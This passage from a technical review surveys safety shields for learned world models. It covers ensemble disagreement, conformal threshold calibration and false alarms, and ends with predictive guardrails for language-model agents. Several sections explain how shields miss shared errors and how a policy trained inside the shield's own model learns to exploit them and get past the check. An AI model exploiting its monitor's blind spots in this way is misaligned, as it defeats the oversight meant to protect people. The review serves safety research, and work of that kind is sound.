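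A shield also has to evaluate unfamiliar actions, which should be easier to detect because the action is one of the predictor's inputs. By step 10 of imagined rollouts, unfamiliar actions had increased the physical error by a factor of 2.6 but the models' disagreement by a factor of only 1.2.

### Removing the motion

The frozen features contained some evidence of the slippery floor, so a complete lack of evidence can't be the explanation. Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier on these features to distinguish slippery-floor inputs from ordinary ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. However, the classifier may have relied on where the block ended up instead of how it moved.

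Next, they tested whether the predictors used the block's motion. They kept the current frame and the actions, but replaced the two earlier frames in one of two ways. They ran the test on 40 rollouts with their three predictors and the original DINO-WM predictor.

- Copies of the current frame removed all visible motion. On the slippery floor, the block had typically been moving 46 pixels across the three frames, more than a third of its width. Removing this motion reduced the original predictor's error in the features by 2.5%, and increased that of the new predictors by 1.7% to 2.8%.
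- Frames from a different rollout increased the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%.

The predictors therefore depend on what the earlier frames show, but make almost no use of how the block moved between them, which is the main evidence that the floor has become slippery. A change that barely affects any member's prediction can't make the members disagree.

The predictors work this way because friction was the same throughout the training data and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Khan and Šiljak expect training with varied friction to fix this problem, but a robot could still meet some other change that was missing from its training.

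They also argue that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't help, because different starting weights can't supply information that no member uses. The argument holds if every member learns to ignore motion. But they didn't test members with different encoders or designs, and a member that used motion might disagree with the others.

The study has other limits. The three predictors trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original predictor, and their errors on held-out data were more than twice as large. Khan and Šiljak compare each changed rollout with an unchanged one, which cancels any general difference in the level of disagreement, but better-trained predictors could still produce alarms at different rates. The experiments cover one task and one world model, in a simulator with no randomness. The probe's typical error of 4.8 pixels is also large compared with the median block error of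 7.9. But correcting for the probe's bias raised the slippery-floor figure from 2.79 to 3.04, so the probe didn't create the effect.

### Familiar behaviour and random behaviour

Disagreement can also stop indicating which errors are larger when the robot behaves differently, even if the physics stays the same. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) used a simulated running robot called Cheetah to test five predictors that also use frozen image features. The rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.678 in situations produced by a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, too small to distinguish from zero, in situations produced by random behaviour. A further test varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from what the trained policy normally produces.

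This is a serious problem for a shield used during training. A new policy behaves almost randomly, so disagreement may be least informative early in training, when the robot most needs protection.

Disagreement did better than the alternatives Vakalis tried. Its rank correlation with error was 0.776 on TD-MPC2 and 0.417 on LeWorldModel, two other types of world model. Combining disagreement with a score for how far a situation lay from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the predictors on which Vakalis had developed the combination, but made it slightly worse for both of the other types. Vakalis therefore recommends disagreement as the default way to rank errors, but considers it informative only near the training data.

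Disagreement that ranks feature errors well may still rank physical errors poorly. In three versions of LeWorldModel, the predicted features changed in nearly the right direction after an action, but the predicted effect on the robot's speed was less accurate than predicting no effect. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement ranked errors in the features far better than errors in the block's position. A shield is meant to prevent physical failures such as a fall down the stairs, so its designer should give more weight to the physical measurements.

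### Rollouts that drift back to the familiar

In some world models, disagreement can fall during a rollout while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found this in recurrent world models of the kind used in the Dreamer family, which includes DreamerV3. They trained models on four simulated movement tasks, with five runs of each, and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. A decoder turned latent states into body positions, so they could compare each 50-step rollout with the simulator's output for the same actions.

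When predictions started from familiar states, the error in body position grew but disagreement between the models stayed low. When they started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the same low level, even though the error kept growing.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions pull a rollout towards latent states that were common in training. For the delivery robot, a rollout that begins with an unusual skid might gradually turn into an ordinary drive along the landing. Every step would be familiar, so the members would agree, even while the real robot was going down the stairs. In their comparison, an ensemble trained on the robot's measured state instead produced an unstable rollout from an unfamiliar state, and its disagreement was high.

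Some of the fall in disagreement is to be expected, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But this can't explain why errors grew in rollouts that started from familiar states while disagreement did not rise. The evidence for the attractor is weaker, since it comes mainly from plots of the rollouts, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations, not definitive findings.

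Khan and Šiljak didn't reproduce the attractor effect. In their frozen-feature model, disagreement grew at a roughly steady rate over 50 steps, but higher disagreement didn't reliably mean larger errors. Vakalis found that predicted states moved towards the training data, but didn't establish the full attractor pattern. The effect may therefore be specific to recurrent models.

Even when the models do disagree, a shield could miss an early warning if it averages disagreement over the whole rollout or checks only the last step. UNISafe's value function keeps the lowest safety margin along the path, so an early warning still counts. This would not help with errors that build up while disagreement stays low throughout.

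### The case for ensembles

A shield can prevent a lot of harm even if ensemble disagreement misses some errors. Disagreement ranks one-step errors fairly well near the training data, and some shields need little more than this. Complete shields have also produced good results. UNISafe prevented most of the tower collapses in its hardware test, and Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold.

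The strongest evidence against using disagreement to detect errors also comes from models that work with images. Many robots can instead use a low-dimensional state, a short list of measurements such as joint angles and speeds. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested an ensemble that uses such a state for a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. This figure pools the steps of each rollout, and both quantities grow with time, but disagreement ranked the errors better than a step count did, so growth over time doesn't fully explain the correlation.

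However, the models disagreed far too little. If their disagreement were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of errors would fall within it. After 100 steps, only 4.6% did. The software fed the average prediction back to every member at each step, which kept their rollouts from drifting apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. The members also shared 89% of their parameters. In a separate test on held-out data, three fully independent networks reached 48%, and five networks with shared parameters reached 42%.

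To match the real errors, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps. A shield that uses a fixed limit on disagreement would therefore allow much larger errors late in a rollout than at the start.

Singh's data cover one robot, with one gait, on flat ground, and the ensemble may have trained on the same recordings. The correlation of 0.90 is good evidence that, under ordinary conditions, the models disagree more when their errors are larger, but it doesn't show what would happen if the ground became slippery.

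Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, built a complete shield, UPSi, on a low-dimensional ensemble. For each predicted quantity, it calculates

$$G=\frac{\text{aleatoric variance}}{\text{aleatoric variance}+\text{epistemic variance}}$$

and averages the results. If the predicted randomness has a variance of 1 and the disagreement a variance of 0.25, G is 0.8. If the disagreement rises to 9, G falls to 0.1. UPSi looks for a plan that keeps every state the robot might reach both safe and above a minimum value of G. In simulation, exploration was substantially safer than with earlier neural-network shields, and reward was similar to that of a standard method with no shield.

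The proof behind UPSi assumes that the average prediction has negligible bias wherever G is high enough. Frauenknecht and colleagues say this typically holds if the networks have enough capacity. But extra capacity can't make up for missing information. On the floor polish, every member makes the same wrong prediction about braking, so disagreement is close to zero and G is close to 1.

### When the policy learns inside the same model

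Shared errors become more dangerous when engineers train the policy inside the model that the shield uses. Training favours actions whose predicted results are too good, as in the example of the car that could escape one obstacle by driving through another. *RENEW* (2026) explains that the rewards gained through this "model exploitation" don't carry over to the real environment.

Suppose the model misses a danger on 1 in 100 of the possible routes past the stairwell. A policy trained elsewhere might propose one of those routes about 1% of the time. But if those routes are shortcuts, a policy trained inside the model will learn to prefer them, because they are fast and safe in simulation, and it might propose one on every trip. The shield would then simulate the route in the same model, find no fall and allow it. Testing the shield on randomly chosen routes would make it look far more reliable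 than it is with this policy.

An ensemble helps if its members make different errors, because engineers can then penalise disagreement during training and block actions on which the members disagree at run time. Neither safeguard catches an error that all the members share. Approximate model-based shielding uses one world model for both the policy and the shield, and Dyna-SAuR uses one ensemble for both.

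*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is almost always possible. A model is exploitable, in the paper's sense, if it predicts that one policy earns more than another when in reality it earns less. This happens in any set of policies that includes all the small variations of some policy, unless the model ranks every policy in the set correctly or all the policies earn the same. The result still holds if the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions. Even a tiny reversal makes a model exploitable under this definition, so the proof doesn't imply that every trained policy will do harm.

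The paper also calculates how far ahead a policy can plan before a reversal larger than ε becomes possible. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

where δ is the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions for the next state and the true distribution. The horizon here is the effective one, 1/(1 − γ), which depends on how strongly the policy discounts future rewards. If designers tolerate a reversal worth one step's full reward, ε is 1 and the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A distance of 0.01 then gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and a distance of 0.0001 gives 101. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore takes a model that is a hundred times more accurate.

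Approximate model-based shielding uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. Guaranteeing no larger reversal over that horizon would require a distance of about 0.000009. Catastrophes make the requirement stricter. If the penalty for a fall is 100 times the largest reward for a single step, the same tolerance is a much smaller fraction of the range of rewards. At a distance of 0.0001, the safe horizon then drops from 101 steps to about 10.

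These are worst-case results, and experiments differ on how much exploitation happens in practice. Berger and colleagues found that imagined rollouts consistently overestimated the reward, probably because they drifted towards familiar states that were also rewarding. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which chooses actions by planning in a learned model, found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated task, with three training runs and ten test episodes each. It attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. Planning this way would help the delivery robot only while it could still stop.

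Engineers could reduce the problem by giving the shield its own model, which would use different training data and different inputs than the policy's model. The shield would then be less likely to approve a route because of the same error that led the policy to choose it. But if both models had learned only from data collected on dry carpet, neither would predict the slide on polish.

### Experiments that would settle the question

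A useful next step would be to repeat the slippery-floor test on a low-dimensional ensemble, such as the one for Singh's four-legged robot. Researchers could reduce the ground's friction partway through a simulated run and compare physical error and disagreement with an otherwise identical run on normal ground. They should test one ensemble that receives only the current state and another that also receives recent states and actions. If disagreement rose early enough in either ensemble, Khan and Šiljak's result might apply mainly to models that use images. If it stayed flat in both, the problem would be much more general.

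For image-based models, Khan and Šiljak propose giving the predictors the block's motion directly, or designing them to infer the dynamics from a short history. They would compare this with an ensemble whose members use different encoders. If only the added motion made disagreement respond to the slippery floor, their explanation would be correct. If different encoders worked as well, designers would have a simpler remedy. They also want to repeat the test on a second frozen-feature system, V-JEPA 2-AC, and to vary the amount of training data.

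Testing the danger of using the same model for training and shielding needs a separate experiment. Researchers could train one policy inside model A and another inside an independently trained model B, run both behind a shield that uses model A, and count the real catastrophes that follow actions the shield allowed. If both policies were equally safe without a shield but the policy from model A had more of these catastrophes, the likely cause would be the errors it shared with the shield.

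These experiments should all record whether disagreement passed the shield's limit before the point of no return, because a rank correlation doesn't show this. If only one in 10,000 of the delivery robot's steps is on polished floor, disagreement could rank its errors almost perfectly over a month of driving and still give no warning before any of its falls.

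## Where to set the threshold, and what false alarms cost

A shield compares a score with a threshold. The score may be the share of simulations that end in a fall, a measure of disagreement or a learned safety value. A threshold that is too permissive can let the delivery robot fall down the stairs, while one that is too strict makes it brake needlessly on the landing. Even a shield with accurate models needs a threshold, and because catastrophes are rare, there is little data for choosing one.

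### What 512 clean rollouts rule out

Suppose approximate model-based shielding simulates 512 futures for a command and finds no fall in any of them. If the true risk is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁵¹², which is 5% when p is 0.58%. Finding no falls therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 0.6%. A robot that passed the stairwell 100 times a day at that risk would fall about once every two days. The bound also applies only to the risk under the model, which may differ from the real risk.

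A designer could choose the threshold by deciding how many needless stops would be as bad as one fall. If that number is N, blocking is worthwhile when the risk of a fall exceeds 1/N, assuming that the block removes the risk. If N is 10,000, the threshold should be 0.01%, but 512 rollouts are too few to measure a risk that small. A command with ten times that risk would produce no simulated falls 60% of the time, so even a shield that reacted to a single simulated fall would usually let it through. The same shield would block 5% of the commands whose risk was exactly at the threshold.

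More rollouts reduce this problem inside the model. On the real landing, showing with 95% confidence that the risk of a fall is below 0.01% per pass takes about 30,000 passes without a fall, or 300 days at 100 passes a day. One fall in that time raises the number to about 47,000 passes. Retraining the policy restarts the count, because the earlier passes tested a different policy.

### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

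Engineers who use conformal prediction look for a threshold that a new case will exceed at a known rate, provided the case comes from the same source as the old ones. This is easier than estimating the probability of catastrophe.

The method gives each case a score, which is larger for stranger cases. For the robot, the score could be the distance between its actual position and the position the model predicted one second earlier. Engineers score 99 drives that they didn't use for training and sort the scores. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 12 centimetres, the error on the next drive has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it.

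To see why, add the next drive's score to the other 99. If all 100 drives come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the others only if it ranks 96th or higher, which covers five ranks out of 100. With n scores and an error rate α, the threshold is the score at rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With fewer than 19 scores, this rank is larger than n for a 5% error rate, so there is no usable threshold.

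The argument holds for any model, though a bad one gets a larger threshold. It requires the 100 scores to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For nine out of ten sets of 99 drives, the true error rate lies between about 2% and 9%. With 999 drives, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

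### What UNISafe's threshold guarantees

UNISafe treats a transition as unfamiliar when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold ε. Seo and colleagues calibrated ε on whole recordings rather than individual steps, because each step of a recording depends on the steps before it. A recording's score is the level of disagreement that only 5% of its steps exceed, and they used the conformal rule to choose ε from the sorted scores. For the block-pulling task, with 100 held-out recordings and a 5% error rate, ε was the 96th smallest score.

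The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 95%, a new recording from the same source will have at most 5% of its steps above ε. For the Jenga robot, which had only 30 held-out recordings, Seo and colleagues relaxed both error rates from 5% to 10%.

For the delivery robot, flagging 5% of steps would mean a false alarm every two seconds on an ordinary drive. A stricter version would score each recording by its highest disagreement, so that most familiar drives had no false alarms. Seo and colleagues found that this set ε too high in practice. Disagreement is noisy, and a few extreme values on familiar data raised the threshold enough to hide unfamiliar transitions.

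The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't cover missed dangers, because the calibration recordings contain only familiar transitions. An ensemble whose members always agreed would never raise an alarm and would still satisfy the guarantee.

How well the calibrated threshold detects danger therefore has to be tested by experiment. Seo and colleagues raised and lowered ε by 0.3 in the test where a simulated car had never entered the failure region during training. They count safe states as positives, so the true negative rate is the share of unsafe states that the shield detected.

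| Threshold | Safe states recognised (true positive rate) | Unsafe states recognised (true negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Calibrated | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Raised by 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

Lowering the threshold roughly doubled the false alarms and caught almost no additional unsafe states. Raising it made the shield miss more than half of the unsafe states. The car's ensemble had ten members. If they all predict the same amount of noise, one member that disagrees with the other nine can raise the score to at most 0.20, which is not enough to cross the higher threshold, whatever that member predicts.

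### A shield changes the data it was calibrated for

Exchangeability fails once the shield starts changing how the robot drives. Suppose engineers calibrate on drives in which the policy passes the stairwell at full speed. With the shield on, the robot brakes, moves slowly along the wall and stops at odd angles, and the calibration drives contain little of this behavior. Engineers could record new drives with the shield on and recalibrate, but the new threshold would change the drives again.

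Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, deal with this by calibrating in two stages. Their simulated car must overtake one vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. The ordinary driving policy, which ignores both vehicles, crashed or left the road in 46% of runs. They trained five safety value functions, each with its own fallback policy, from different random starting weights.

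The first stage calibrates the handover to the fallback. Tabbara and colleagues ran the fallback from each of 10,000 states, one per simulated drive, and compared the safety value it achieved with the value the network had predicted. The conformal score is the amount by which the network overestimated this value, or zero if it didn't. The shield then subtracts the calibrated amount, q, from every prediction and hands over when the result for the next state is zero or less.

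This stage guarantees that the corrected prediction is low enough with a chosen probability, but only if the states encountered in use are exchangeable with the calibration states. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may not hold, because the correction affects when the shield hands over control.

In Tabbara and colleagues' experiments, stricter settings didn't reliably reduce violations. The worst network needed the largest correction, 2.37 compared with 0.87 for the best, so it handed control to the fallback early and often, but it still had violations in 22% of runs. The researchers think the fallback was taking over far from the other vehicles and the road's edge, where it had little training. Extra caution can therefore cause accidents if the fallback performs poorly in the situations where it takes over. Each test had only 50 runs, however, so chance may explain part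 of the pattern.

The second stage tests the finished system. With every threshold fixed, engineers run it from N fresh starting states and count the k runs that contain a violation. The probability that another run will be safe then follows

$$\text{Beta}(N-k,\;k+1)$$

a distribution that narrows as N grows. Because these runs include the shield, they cover whatever it does to the states the car visits. The result holds if the starting states match those in deployment and the test environment behaves like the real one. But this stage is counting again, with the same limits. For 512 runs without a violation, the formula gives the same 0.6% as before.

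The ensemble's rule is permissive because the ordinary policy keeps control as long as at least one of the five calibrated networks classifies the next state as safe. Under the worst-member rule, a single network could block an action. If none of the five classifies the next state as safe, the network with the highest corrected value supplies the fallback.

The ensemble had violations in 4% of 50 runs, compared with 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6% for its members on their own. The member with the 22% rate did little harm, probably because the large correction seldom left it with the highest value. The ensemble did worse than its best member, but only by one run. Two violations in 50 runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 12%. An ensemble of just the first two networks had violations in 12% of runs, so one good member isn't always enough.

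### Thresholds that adapt while the robot runs

Adaptive conformal inference avoids the need for exchangeability by adjusting the threshold after every step. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a learned safety value. Their method, ACoFi, predicts the safety value of an action, then computes an updated value from the next camera image. If the prediction was too high by more than the current margin, the step counts as an error. The method sets the margin from its past errors, using a working error rate α_t that changes by

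$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where α is the target error rate, err_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ controls the speed of adjustment. In the first of their two experiments, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each error then lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the shield more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.01. The two changes cancel when one step in five is an error, so the long-run error rate settles at 20% whatever the data look like.

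With these settings and α_t starting at 0.2, the error rate over T steps is within 17/T of the target. The difference is negligible after 10,000 steps, but the guarantee still allows up to 37 errors in the first 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving for the delivery robot.

Like a cost budget in training, this guarantee limits an average, so a shield could meet it even if its predictions were accurate all along the corridor but wrong at the top of the stairs. The guarantee also applies to the learned safety value, not to real collisions. Huriot and colleagues count a violation whenever that value falls too low, and they call the result a soft guarantee.

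ACoFi was tested on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. The figures are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps and cover two of the five target error rates tested.

| Shield | Steps with too low a safety value | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 0.96 |
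| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

ACoFi cut violations to as little as a seventh of the number with a fixed threshold, and used the fallback only slightly more. Most of the lost performance came from having a shield at all. The car already reached four fifths fewer goals with the fixed threshold than without a shield, and ACoFi reached up to 1.32 goals with other settings.

In the other experiment, on a simpler simulated car, Huriot and colleagues randomly disturbed the speed, the steering or both. ACoFi again had fewer violations than the fixed threshold in every case. With steering disturbed, for example, ACoFi averaged 1.7 violating steps per run of about 600 steps, while the fixed threshold averaged 4.8. Every car reached all its goals, so the extra caution did little harm in this easier setting.

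### Measuring the model's error directly

ACoFi's error signal can miss prediction errors because both of the values it compares come from the same learned function. Cao and Bansal demonstrate this with the slippery patch on which ensemble disagreement also stays low. The patch makes a car move 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicts. The value function was trained in that inaccurate model, and its output indicated that the car was getting safer. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, and the car hit the obstacle.

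In September 2026, Cao and Bansal proposed using the world model's observed error instead. At each step, their shield measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent distances into a radius around the next predicted state. The shield then decides whether to block the action based on the lowest safety value it finds within that radius. A separate calibration on whole recordings, similar to UNISafe's, caps the radius so that the search stays near states that make physical sense.

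The guarantee combines both calibrations. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration recordings, then with probability at least 1 − α_cal

$$\text{share of steps with an error outside the radius}\;\le\;\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{\lambda T}$$

where α_traj is the share of steps that the recording-level calibration allows above the cap. With the settings for their simulated robot arm, the limit is 30% of steps plus 17/T, with 95% probability. For the real arm it is 45% plus 17/T, with only 75% probability. These limits are very loose, and they apply to prediction errors, not to failures. Cao and Bansal also point out that recovery movements may be missing from the calibration recordings, which would break exchangeability just as in the other methods.

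The experimental results are stronger than the guarantee. Cao and Bansal tested four shields on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded successes and failures in 480 runs. When the recorded movement jerked the tomato out of the pan, their shield and UNISafe still prevented many failures, while ACoFi and a shield with no adjustment for uncertainty prevented few. When the world model received its camera images ten steps late, their shield rescued twice as many failed throws as the best competitor.

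In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while Cao and Bansal's shield finished the task most often.

Like any check on observed errors, this shield reacts only after a step has gone wrong, and by then the robot may no longer have room to stop.

### Certifying a policy before it runs

The methods so far decide when to block an action. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use conformal prediction to certify a policy in advance, so that it can run without a shield. Their Conformal Safety Analysis works as follows:

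1. Train one dynamics model that predicts a single next state.
2. Compare its K-step rollouts with real trajectories under the policy, and calibrate how far the real state can be from the predicted one at each step.
3. Simulate the policy from N new starting states, and surround every predicted state with a region of that size.
4. Count a starting state as verified if none of its regions touches an unsafe state.

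If V is the set of verified starting states, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least

$$\left(\frac{|V|}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

where α is the error rate of the calibration and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, these settings certify a safety probability of only 83%. Certifying 99.9% would require α and δ to add up to less than 0.001, and therefore at least 1,000 calibration trajectories for α alone.

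The theorem makes no assumption about the form of the dynamics, which may be random, but it assumes that the calibrated error limit holds with probability 1 − α from every starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states. Adding the two chances of failure, instead of multiplying the chances of success, avoids that assumption and gives nearly the same figure. The certificate applies to one fixed policy and one source of starting states, so engineers must recalibrate whenever they change either.

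Ma and colleagues also train the policy to be easy to certify. The training rewards small error regions and safe predicted states, and it lengthens K as the policy improves. On a cart-pole balancing task, their policy kept a high certified probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful certificate beyond 20. On the drone tasks, some comparison methods matched the certificates of Ma and colleagues' policy, but only because the drone had learned to hover in place, which earned almost no reward.

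### How much safe behaviour a shield must block

Catastrophes are rare, so most alarms will be false even if the shield seldom blocks a safe command. Suppose one command in 100,000 would lead to a fall, and the shield wrongly blocks one safe command in 1,000. About 100 of every 101 blocks are needless, and the delivery robot brakes for no reason every 100 seconds. People who work around it may well ask for a higher threshold or an off switch.

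Lowering the false-alarm rate requires a score that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, which no threshold can provide. In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a world model's latent states separate the two. They group similar latent states and similar actions into cells, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a hazard. They prove that a shield that makes one decision per cell must block at least this share of safe actions to block every recorded hazard, because it can block a hazard only by blocking the whole cell.

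Their test was a simulated maze in which a ball had to reach a goal. A block stood in a random place, and only the camera images showed where. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. They compared three designs from earlier work:

- a classifier on top of a world model that had trained without safety labels
- a classifier on top of a world model that had trained with safety labels as an additional target
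- a separate image encoder that trained only on the safety labels, placed beside the unchanged world model

Each shield was calibrated to miss 2% of hazards. Unlike UNISafe's calibration, this one uses scores from hazards, and its guarantee limits missed hazards instead of false alarms.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Missed hazards involving the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
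| World model without labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With no shield, the planner also reached 72% of its reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The shield with the separate encoder cut these to 6% and 1% without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two shields had fewer wall contacts, at 1% or less, mostly because they stopped the ball so often.

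The fourth column shows that a low average miss rate, which is what the conformal guarantee provides, can hide a high miss rate for one kind of hazard. All three shields missed about 2% of hazards overall, as guaranteed, but the first missed 15% of those caused by the block because its latent state barely represented the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The first shield never distinguished the two scenes, while the separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs. Similarly, a shield for the delivery robot that reliably avoided walls could meet its overall target and still miss the stairs.

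Stricter calibration blocks many more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the permitted miss rate from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions blocked rose from 30% to 67% for the world model without labels, and from 16% to 28% for the separate encoder. At a permitted miss rate of 20%, all three designs blocked about 4%. So the choice of encoder matters most when the safety requirement is strict.

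Calibrating on hazards also requires recorded examples of them, at least 49 for a miss rate of 2% and at least 999 for 0.1%. Recording 999 real falls down stairs is impractical, but engineers could use a taped outline of the stairs or a simulator instead.

The overlap depends on how finely the latent states are divided. With half as many groups, the separate encoder's overlap rose to 52–54%, and with twice as many it fell to 37%, but it stayed far below the others in both cases. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a group, so the overlap isn't a strict minimum for the shields in the table. The study covers one maze and one kind of world model. Its guarantee applies to the random actions in the recordings, and the miss rate may differ for a planner that proposes other actions.

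### Training behind a shield

Blocking actions during training also changes what the system learns. Suppose the policy proposes driving at the stairs, the shield brakes instead, and the robot stops safely. The training record could pair this safe result with either the proposed command or the executed one.

A safety critic should learn from the executed command. If engineers paired the safe stop with the proposed command instead, the critic would learn that driving at the stairs ends in a safe stop. Its risk estimate for that command would fall with every successful block until the shield let the command through.

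The task policy, by contrast, has to learn what reward it can get with the shield on, so Recovery RL attributes the outcome of each rescue to the action the policy proposed. What the policy learns is valid only while the shield stays on, because it has never experienced the consequences of the proposals the shield overrode.

The predictive shield of Jin and colleagues simulates the agent together with the shield's corrections, and it uses both kinds of record. Its model of the environment stores the executed action and what followed, while a temporary copy of the agent's reward estimates records the result of the corrected action as the result of the proposed one. The agent uses these updated estimates to choose an action, which the shield still checks before the agent carries it out. The shield can therefore choose among safe actions by expected reward instead of always stopping.

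Jin and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds that changed after training. In the first, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. An ordinary shield that replaced unsafe moves with a stop kept the agent safe but left it permanently stuck. The predictive shield also got stuck when it checked only the immediate move. When it looked one step further, the agent found a way round, and its routes were on average about 6% longer than the shortest possible. Looking two steps further reduced the excess to about 5% but increased the computation per move from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. Part of the excess came from occasional random moves, which Jin and colleagues included so that the agent could escape loops.

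In the second grid world, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third time step. The ordinary shield did best because stopping at the gate happened to be the right choice. The predictive shield's routes were about 6% longer than the best possible, and those of an agent retrained in the changed world were 35% longer. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the best route would have gone around it, but an agent with the ordinary shield would still have waited.

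A policy may also be unable to continue the task after the shield interrupts it. Cao and Bansal attribute some of their unfinished runs to the fallback moving the arm back to a safe position from which the task policy had never been trained to resume. Training the policy with the shield on would give it practice at resuming from such positions.

Moving obstacles make it much harder to choose a good safe action. To keep a strict guarantee, the shield has to avoid every place an obstacle could reach. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle moving one square at a time could be in any of 25 squares after three steps, which is more than half their grid. If a person walked across the landing, a shield with that guarantee would likewise leave the delivery robot almost nowhere to go.

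## Does prediction protect agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model reads a task written in plain language, looks at the screen, and issues clicks and commands until it finishes. It can do harm by deleting files, sending emails or changing a computer's settings, whereas the delivery robot can do harm only by moving.

In these agents, the policy is a language model, a state is what the screen and files contain, and an action is a click, a command or a call to a software tool. Designers describe harm in words, such as "never publish personal data", because they have no measurement like the distance to the top step. The dynamics model is often another language model, or the same one with different instructions, and it describes in writing what the action would do.

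*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the operating system's Python version while setting up a Python project. The project then runs, but services that needed the old version break, and fixing this may require reinstalling the operating system. The command looks like routine maintenance, so a check of the current step alone would probably allow it.

Computer agents are easier to shield than the robot in one respect, because they can usually wait for the shield to check an action. An unsent email does no harm while the shield takes ten seconds to check it.

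Five predictive guardrails, as this literature calls such shields, appeared between February and August 2026. All of them rely on a single predictor, and none uses an ensemble:

- SafePred, the system that Chen and colleagues built, prompts one language model to predict consequences.
- Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, train one language model to predict the next state and withhold dangerous tools.
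- Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train one language model, VANGUARD, both to forecast and to judge.
- *SeerGuard* (2026) uses one world model to predict what an action on a phone screen will do.
- Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, train one small latent world model.

So none of these guardrails can measure disagreement, and they can't use the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues, which compares several weighted theories. Asking one language model the same question many times wouldn't fix this, since every answer would share that model's errors.

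### SafePred: forecasts checked against written rules

Before the task starts, a language model turns safety documents into a list of rules and merges the duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that actions must serve the task. It then handles each proposed action as follows:

1. The predictor receives the screen's contents as text, the task, the agent's plan, the recent steps, the rules and the proposed action.
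2. It describes the immediate change to the screen and, separately, the longer-term effect, such as an obstacle that no later step can undo.
3. It lists the rules the action would break and explains why. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within the threshold, the agent carries out the action.
5. Otherwise SafePred blocks the action and returns the explanation. The agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

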